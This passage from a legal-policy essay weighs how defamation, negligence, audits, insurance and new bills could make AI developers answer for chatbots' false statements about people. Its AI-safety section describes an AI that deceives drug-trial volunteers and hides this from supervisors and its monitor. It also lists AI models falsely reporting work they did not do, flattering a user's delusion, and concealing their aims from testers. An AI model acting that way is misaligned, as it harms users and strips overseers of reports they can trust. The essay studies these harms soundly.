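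Ignorance that a statement is false protects a developer only until someone supplies proof. Henderson and colleagues cite a California appeal court's 2023 decision in *Collins v. Waters*. Even after her opponent in a congressional campaign showed her an official document to the contrary, the defendant kept saying that he had received a dishonourable discharge. The court held that her failure to check the document could support a finding of actual malice.

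Private claimants also need to prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages when the statement involves a matter of public concern. If Dr Velling could show only negligence, she might have to show what she had lost, which would be difficult if patients had simply gone elsewhere.

An injunction against specified claims, like the one in Munich, makes silence about those claims the safest response. Vetrugno notes that the court refused to limit its order to Germany, so users in other countries could lose information as well. The main objection to such injunctions is that a forbidden claim may later become true. Careful drafting can help, as in the Hamm judgment, where the first ban stops the clinic from calling its directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery "unless" they have completed the training.

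### Rules about design and warnings

Under a negligence rule aimed at design, which Volokh supports for private claimants, a developer is liable only if it left out a reasonable precaution. Dr Velling's expert might propose that the chatbot compare addresses before it links a court case to a person. Suppose this check costs $1 million a year and prevents 20% of the false statements and complaints in the earlier example. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay the other 160 complainants, so the check would save it money only if awards exceeded $20,000. If a court accepted the check as reasonable care, the developer would owe those 160 people nothing, and the check would save it money once awards exceeded $4,000.

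The check would protect dentists who never complain. But a developer could also satisfy this rule by refusing to discuss anyone's legal history, which would remove true reports of verdicts along with false ones. The ordinary negligence test doesn't hold the developer liable for withholding answers, so its incentive to answer would have to come from the income those answers bring in.

Critics also object that the largest companies can define what counts as reasonable. The Hamm judges applied a different standard to the clinic's precautions. They said that patients were bound to ask about specialist titles, and that the clinic's easy repair after the complaint proved it could have prevented the error before launch. The clinic said the chatbot had learned only from its website and similar texts, which contained no false claim about the directors' titles, but accurate source material had not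 been enough.

A defence based on warnings gives developers the least reason to improve their models, because the cheapest response is to put a larger warning under every answer. The nearest example is OpenAI's victory in Georgia, where warnings were one factor. A larger warning doesn't remove any true statements, but readers who take it seriously will doubt the true answers as well as the false ones.

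The clinic argued that patients know chatbots make mistakes. The Hamm judges found no evidence for this and thought many consumers trust computers more than people. They added that the clinic would be unlikely to install a chatbot its customers distrusted. Henderson and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised "Instant Answers" in an app store while warning users about errors.

Supporters of the defence can reply that a warning sometimes prevents a false belief. A court could therefore credit only warnings that express doubt about the particular answer, such as "I found a case against a Nora Velling in another state and can't tell whether she is the same person." Henderson and colleagues suggest that an effective warning might also increase the liability of a user who repeats the claim.

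### Rules based on measured results

Binns and Edwards end by hinting at a more systemic, "environmental" approach to false output. A charge on measured error rates would resemble a pollution charge. An auditor would check a sample of a chatbot's answers, estimate how many false ones it gives in a year, and bill the developer whether or not anyone complained. None of the legal systems in these cases has such a charge.

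A charge on false answers alone would encourage refusal, so the developer should also pay for true answers that it withholds. Take the earlier example in which a true answer is worth 1 to the developer and 4 in total, and a false one does harm of 9. Suppose the developer pays 9 for each false answer and 3 for each withheld answer that would have been right. If p is the chance of being right, answering is better for the developer than silence when

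p − 9(1 − p) > −3p, or p > 9/13, about 69%

That is also the confidence at which an answer does more good than harm overall. The developer's incentive to improve is still slightly weak, because turning a false answer into a true one gains the developer 10 but is worth 13 to everyone combined.

Dr Velling would benefit if the charge led to a better model, but she would receive no money. American courts would probably object to a government charge on false speech in general, since much of it harms nobody. A legislature could limit the charge to damaging statements about identifiable people, or offer protection from lawsuits in return for good results.

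A safe harbour shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Henderson and colleagues propose one for developers that follow best practices. The conditions could instead depend on results. A developer would have to publish audited rates of false answers and unnecessary refusals, keep both below set limits, and still correct errors after notice. Testing would then help protect the developer, not only create evidence for claimants.

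Suppose the limits are 2% for false answers and 5% for unnecessary refusals. In the earlier example of 1,000 dentists, the more accurate chatbot gave 15 false answers and would qualify, but the original gave 40 and would not. The chatbot that gave every dentist a clean record was wrong about 100 of them, so it would not qualify either, and neither would the one that refused every question.

The main objection is that Dr Velling would get no damages for the first false answer if the developer had qualified for protection. The rule could require protected developers to pay a fixed sum to anyone who proves an error, which she could claim without a lawsuit. Developers might also train on the audit questions, so auditors should choose the names after the developer has finished the model.

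| Rule | Nearest example or proposal | Cheapest lawful response | True information at risk | Help for Dr Velling if she never learns of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | English libel law | Pay low awards, improve the model if they are higher, refuse if they are very high | Every answer about people, at very high awards | Only if awards justify a better model |
| Duty of accuracy | European data-protection law | Block the person who asks | Everything about that person | Little |
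| Liability after notice | German autocomplete ruling | Block the name or claim | Anything a complaint covers, including a dishonest one | None |
| Actual malice | American law on public figures | Avoid specific knowledge, then fix what a letter proves | Little | None |
| Injunction | Munich order | Never make the listed claims | Listed claims that become true | None |
| Negligence in design | Volokh; Henderson and colleagues propose a similar standard | Adopt expected precautions or refuse the subject | Depends on the precaution | Yes, if the precaution is general |
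| Warnings as a defence | Georgia ruling, in part | Warn under every answer | None removed, but readers trust all answers less | None |
| Charge on error rates | None in force | Improve the model, if refusals also cost money | Little on audited subjects | Yes |
| Audited safe harbour | Best-practice version from Henderson and colleagues | Get both rates below the limits | Little on audited subjects | Yes |

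### Corrections as evidence

Under any rule that depends on what the developer knew, a reviewer's correction can become evidence against the developer. For example, if a reviewer corrected the claim about Dr Velling in March and the chatbot repeated it in June, the correction could help show that the developer knew the claim was false.

In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a design defect, though they may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. But the March correction came before the June injury, so the rule would not cover it.

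Henderson and colleagues look to a less familiar part of Section 230, subsection (c)(2), which protects online services from civil liability when they remove, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". They argue that this protection extends to removing false and defamatory statements, whoever created them. They conclude that trying to remove falsehoods should not make a developer liable if it would not otherwise be liable for its design. A developer with a careless design would remain liable.

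Adam Candeub and Volokh argue for a narrower reading, in which "otherwise objectionable" covers only the kinds of speech that lawmakers could regulate on electronic media. Henderson and colleagues reply that the text contains no such limit, and that telecommunications law could regulate defamation anyway.

Even Henderson and colleagues' broad reading might favour deletion over honest correction. A filter that removes the malpractice claim restricts access to material, which is the conduct the provision describes, but a reviewer who writes "I have no information about Dr Velling" and trains the model on it creates new text. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the protection may not extend to messages the company writes.

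A new statute could protect both kinds of correction by barring claimants from using them as proof of the developer's knowledge. Developers might then make token fixes and claim protection, so the statute should still allow other evidence. Dr Velling, for example, could rely on her own letter and the developer's failure to act after receiving it.

### Whether a court could trust an error rate

Claims about dentists are relatively easy to check because public registers record discipline and courts record lawsuits. An auditor can check whether a dental board suspended someone in 2019. But nobody keeps a complete record of private settlements or unreported accusations, so a claim that colleagues accused a dentist of overcharging may be impossible to mark as true or false.

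Samples also need to be large. Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is 1.5% and the limit is 2%. In a random sample of 1,000 dentists it would make about 15 errors, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 2.5%, so the developer could not show that the chatbot had met the limit. The developer would need about 4,400 dentists for an 80% chance of showing this, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a chatbot exactly at the limit.

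Rare false accusations are harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation, an auditor would need about 30,000 independent answers with none.

If a program marks the answers, it can make more mistakes than the chatbot. Suppose it marks 1% of true answers as false and misses a tenth of the false ones. A chatbot that is wrong 1.5% of the time would then appear to be wrong 2.3% of the time. People could recheck the answers marked false, about 23 in every 1,000, at modest cost.

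An audit's result also depends on the questions asked. Henderson and colleagues compare four prompts about a man called Brian Lee. A false report that he committed robbery is a factual claim if the user asked what crimes he had committed, but fiction if the user asked for a story about a robbery by someone with that name. A request for facts to support an accusation falls somewhere in between. The Hamm judges left open whether a leading question would excuse a false answer. An auditor would have to choose the mix of questions in advance, preferably by sampling what users ask.

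Unnecessary refusals are hard to count because "I have no information about Dr Velling" may be an honest answer. The auditor could ask the model the same question several times without the product's outer rules. If the model reliably answered correctly but the product declined, the refusal was unnecessary. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the model without those rules, and this method would miss refusals that came from training.

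Courts could therefore use audited error rates for documented facts, such as licences and verdicts, but not yet for accusations in general. An error rate can't show whether carelessness caused a particular answer, but a judge could still learn more from it than from the testimony in Georgia that OpenAI led its industry in reducing errors.

### Pending cases and bills

The Hamm ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The judges had given leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and Vetrugno expects that court to take up the question, but it is unclear whether the clinic has appealed. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision and finds signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like other content on a company's website.

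The Hamm judges gave two reasons that would reward different conduct. The main reason was that a chatbot's answers are the clinic's own business conduct, so its precautions did not matter. If the Federal Court of Justice upholds only this reason, a filter on a troublesome word may remain the cheapest response. The judges also found that, even under the more lenient rules the clinic relied on, it should have tested obvious questions before launch. If the higher court adopts the second reason too, businesses would have to look for errors before anyone complains.

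The case concerned false praise, which defamation law usually doesn't cover, and a consumer association could sue without finding a harmed patient. But it involved a business misdescribing its own doctors to customers, so the ruling does not settle what OpenAI would owe Dr Velling if ChatGPT invented a lawsuit against her.

The European Union's AI Act offers her little help either. LG München I found that the parts relevant to the publishers' case left existing legal remedies in place and added only the option of complaining to a market regulator.

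In the United States, the proposal closest to Dr Velling's situation is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Dr Velling is a third party because her patient used the chatbot. How much the bill would help her would depend on whether it counts damage to reputation as harm and what it requires her to prove. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the proposal as a draft released on October 7, the same day the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat presented a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks.

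A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable for omitting reasonable safeguards against hacking by AI agents if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agents could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes no similar provision for false statements. Under a similar clause on defamation, a developer's general knowledge that models invent accusations would count against it, which is generally not the case under the actual-malice rule.

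Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Democrats won both chambers in November. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Those tests could measure how often a system gets facts about people wrong, if lawmakers asked for it.

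*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) points out that states may act first, since Democrats also took full control of six more of them. Federal law could limit what those states do. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The Senate proposal in CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* would override state laws on certain risks, such as AI-designed biological weapons. Ordinary defamation law does not single out AI, so Dr Velling's claim could probably still proceed under either proposal. The House draft might block a state law that charged developers for their models' error rates.

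## Liability for AI falsehoods as part of AI safety strategy

Much of the case for stricter AI liability comes from concerns about AI safety rather than defamation. People who work on AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. They want tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, to make developers more careful before a disaster happens. Defamation suits are a small, early test of that idea, because courts must decide what a developer owes to strangers.

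### Strict liability and near misses

Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers profit from powerful systems while strangers bear much of the danger, so they take more risks than they would if they had to pay for all the harm. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, also by Weil, describes two gaps in American law. An injured person usually has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not releasing the system doesn't count. After the largest disasters, victims may also be unable to collect compensation, because the damage could bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts.

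Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. Judges could introduce it through an existing rule that makes people pay for physical harm from abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, even when they take care. For disasters too large to compensate, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, when a small harm shows that a far larger one was possible.

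His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the 100 people would therefore receive another $20 million.

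That award makes the developer bear the full risk only if it expects a near miss to expose the system. If the chance of such a near miss were one in ten, the developer would expect at release to pay an average of $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Multiplying the award by ten would correct this in theory, but $20 billion might bankrupt the developer, which would then pay only part of it.

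American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards many times the compensation. Here the multiple is 200, so Weil looks mainly to legislatures. He concedes that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, but points out that regulators must make the same estimate earlier and with less information. He also thinks negligence law requires too little, because it demands only established precautions and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

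*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that broad strict liability would make customers pay twice for the same cover, since many injured people already have health insurance. This objection matters less for defamation, because few people insure their reputations.

Weil's plan fails if dangerous systems give no warning. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepted that companies might prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. A name block does something similar on a small scale. Weil would therefore limit punitive damages to cases where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

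Most false accusations would fail that test. Comparing addresses would stop a chatbot from confusing Dr Velling with her namesake, but it wouldn't make any system less likely to deceive its supervisors. Her lost business isn't physical harm either, so the rule on dangerous activities wouldn't help her. Her case would be more relevant to safety if tests showed that the model internally represented her record as clean but accused her anyway because the user seemed to want a scandal. A model that misleads users to please them might mislead its supervisors too.

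### A standard for statements instead of damage

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard against negligent falsehoods that judges AI systems by what they state, whether or not harm follows. The paper argues that tracing harm is slow and expensive, and that a test based on damage would miss people who never learn that a system deceived them. A patient who avoids Dr Velling because of an invented lawsuit is one of those people.

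They also chose to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, because an outsider can check whether a statement is true more easily than whether the system believes it. An honesty rule would also leave a loophole that they call "strategic delusion". If the law punished only statements that contradicted a model's internal representations, a developer could train a model to represent every dentist as blameless, and it would keep misinforming patients without breaking the rule.

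Industry or government could set up institutions to apply the standard. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenges to individual statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. The minimum standard could rise as systems improved. Evans and colleagues think AI can be held to stricter rules than people, because AI systems are easier to monitor and protecting a machine's freedom to lie matters less.

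They worry most that a government or party could capture the bodies that decide what is true. They would let systems propose unconventional theories, and they advise adjudicators not to rely heavily on past rulings about truth.

A system that refused every question would pass the standard, as it would on the main honesty score in the MASK benchmark, so a regulator who adopted the standard would also have to measure refusals.

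### What defamation suits could contribute

A damages award affects one developer, but a ruling that a company is responsible for its chatbot's words can guide later cases about other harms, such as an AI agent deceiving an investor. So far there are few cases to cite. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Eugene Volokh counted the eighth and ninth libel suits over AI output in American courts.

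In the new suits, Sergii Grybniak claims that Google's and X's AI products falsely reported that a federal court had found he committed fraud. The court had ruled against him only for selling securities without registering them, and he later settled without admitting the allegations. A duty to summarize court records accurately would require a skill that also helps people who ask about medical studies or tax rules. Volokh also mentions *Battle v. Microsoft*, the American dispute closest to Dr Velling's, in which an AI product merged documents about two people with similar names.

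Lawsuits can also reveal internal records. Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, as Robby Starbuck's has, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. A claimant could ask how often a model invented criminal records in testing and what managers did about it. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) notes that lawsuits have accused social media companies of hiding internal data on how addictive their platforms were. But a settlement can end the process before any records become public, and a judge can keep documents confidential.

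Insurance could give developers a reason to improve their models even in years when nobody sues. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurers have an incentive to measure risks and find effective precautions, though probably only if developers face liability. In the earlier example, 200 people a year complained about the original chatbot and 40 about the better model. If each complaint cost an insurer $150,000, premiums based on risk would be about $30 million for the original and $6 million for the better model. The $24 million saving would exceed the $20 million cost of the improvement.

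Lawsuits might also make it routine to count AI errors. The law firm Benesch reads the Georgia ruling for OpenAI as a refusal to punish a company for a problem it was trying to solve, which gives other developers a reason to document similar efforts. Benesch also advises claimants to gather proof of repeated errors, so both sides would have reason to count them. But a developer's records can help claimants, a difficulty that companies hit by cyberattacks have faced for years.

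### The evidence from cybersecurity

The US government once hoped that insurers would make companies protect their computers better. A California law passed in 2002 required companies to report stolen personal data. Lawsuits followed, and insurers started covering the cost. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance. It expected insurers to learn which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them.

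Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly didn't happen. Companies had no duty to report many attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires that showed whether a company encrypted its files but not whether it did so properly. Most ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry. With that pricing, the developer in the example would pay the same premium for either model and lose its $24 million reason to improve.

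AI errors may be even harder to price. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent, than with chatbots that give bad advice. They worry that insurers will ask for symbolic safeguards that help in court without making the systems safer. A larger warning under every answer would be one example.

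Many insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A rich developer without insurance would still pay its own damages, so it would keep its incentive to avoid them, but a small one might go bankrupt instead.

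Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a more favorable view of the cybersecurity record. It credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, standard practice. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that a company can adopt it and still forget to enable it on older accounts. Insurers may be able to spread a well-understood precaution, such as checking an AI summary against its sources, even if they can't discover better ones.

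The most troubling evidence is that fear of lawsuits can keep companies from writing down what went wrong. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. They found that lawyers often took charge after a cyberattack and hired the technical investigators themselves. American law protects some communications with lawyers, and some work done to prepare for lawsuits, from discovery. After two court rulings made lawyers doubt that this protection would cover an investigator's report, many made sure that no report was written.

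None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. Another former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to describe a server as vulnerable. Lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, since a client might follow three of nine suggestions and then be sued over the other six.

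The companies with the worst security were among the least likely to get a written account of what went wrong. Investigators said this made repairs harder, because technical staff had no document to show managers when asking for money. Some lawyers disagreed and thought spoken advice was enough.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews like these can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. The effect was also weaker before an attack. Lawyers sometimes toned down security assessments, but most interviewees thought the benefit of finding weaknesses far outweighed the legal risk.

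AI developers would probably follow the same pattern. They are unlikely to stop measuring general error rates, because they need them to build a product that people will use. An investigation into why a chatbot accused one dentist is easier to skip, and keeping a record of it carries more legal risk. Yet that investigation could reveal whether the same confusion affects thousands of other people.

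Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods suggest protecting investigation records whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific facts about each attack. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a developer could study the error about Dr Velling in private if it reported how many other people the error affected. In their article on AI, Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting rules to liability for similar reasons and praise California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators, too, would struggle to know which safeguards work.

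### Deception that defames nobody

Safety researchers want an AI system to report truthfully what it did, what it knows and what it is trying to do, because people can't supervise a system whose reports they can't trust. Few false reports of this kind damage anyone's reputation.

| What the system does | Likely defamation claim? | What else might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a malpractice verdict against Dr Velling | Yes, if she finds out | European data-protection law |
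| Tells a customer about a refund that doesn't exist | No | Consumer law |
| Assures a user that his delusion is a scientific breakthrough | No | Negligence or product liability, if someone gets hurt |
| Reports that it tested a program when it didn't | No | Perhaps a contract claim, if the user loses money |
| Deceives volunteers into joining a drug trial | No | Injury claims, and punitive damages under Weil's proposal |
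| Hides its aims from its developer during testing | No | Usually nothing |

Defamation law can also punish an honest mistake, as when a model confuses Dr Velling with her namesake. A developer that only wanted to avoid defamation claims would have no reason to fix the false report about the program. The experiments on GPT-4.1 showed that the effects of training a model to admit its mistakes can spread to unrelated subjects, but a defamation claim doesn't require the developer to do that training.

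The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces a complaint filed in San Francisco in April 2026 by a woman whose ex-boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI designed its model GPT-4o "to never say no" and that ChatGPT encouraged his beliefs that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. When he asked whether he needed help, ChatGPT allegedly rated him "level 10 in sanity".

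If she proved this design was careless, OpenAI would have to change how its models respond to mistaken users in general, which a name block could not do. But she also alleges that OpenAI restored his account after its safety system had closed it, and that it failed to act when she complained. A ruling on those grounds alone would give OpenAI a reason to close dangerous accounts faster, but not to make its chatbot flatter other users less.

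Developers have easy ways to respond to these suits too. By the end of 2025, people had filed at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies over suicides, psychosis and other harms, according to Psychiatric Times. Character Technologies banned minors from open-ended chats in November 2025. The ban may well protect children, but it doesn't make the chatbot more truthful with adults.

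A rule would cover more falsehoods if it applied to any seriously misleading statement and let someone other than the person described enforce it. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 under its law on unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices, and a state can often bring such a case without finding a victim who can prove a loss. In the Hamm case, a consumer association similarly sued over invented medical titles. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state bills that would make companies liable for losses caused by misleading answers from their customer-service chatbots. These bills would cover the invented refund, although a company could comply by correcting what its chatbot tells customers about its own products.

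Intent is another barrier. A fraud claim normally requires proof that someone meant to deceive, and a developer can easily reply that software has no mental states. A 2025 bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly would have barred that defense and presumed that an AI system had a given state of mind if a person who did the same thing would have had it. If a similar rule applied to the drug trial, the court could treat the system's deception much as it would treat a dishonest recruiter's.

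The Rhode Island bill would also have made developers liable for harm to people who, like Dr Velling, never used the system. A Rhode Island General Assembly press release quotes Weil in support of the bill. A developer could defend itself by showing that the system met the standard of care that applies to a person doing the same task. This defense might fail in Dr Velling's case, because a person who read the court record would probably have noticed the other dentist's address. Legislators introduced another bill on AI injuries, *H 8052* (2026), in February.

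A New York bill listed by BillTrack50 would make developers of models that cost over $100 million to train strictly liable for injuries to non-users. It was in committee in January 2026. Whether either state's approach would help Dr Velling depends on whether a damaged reputation counts as an injury.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, has drafted a strict-liability bill that would let people sue within six years of discovering an injury. This would help victims who learn of a false statement late, if the bill covered harm to reputation. The bill would also bar liability waivers and forced arbitration. A companion draft would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, because developers now use contracts to shift liability to businesses that can't test the underlying model.

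These suits and bills reach flattery and misleading advice better than defamation law does, but most still need a victim with a loss. When a model misreports its aims to the engineers who test it, the company is both the deceived party and the one a court would hold responsible, so nobody sues. Liability also does little to encourage research on detecting such deception. Weil's post for the Institute for Law & AI calls safety research a public good, and a developer that found a detection method would pay for the work while its competitors shared the benefit. Catching this kind of dishonesty would take outside testers with access to the model before release, similar to the certification bodies that Evans and colleagues proposed, and probably public money for the testers' methods.
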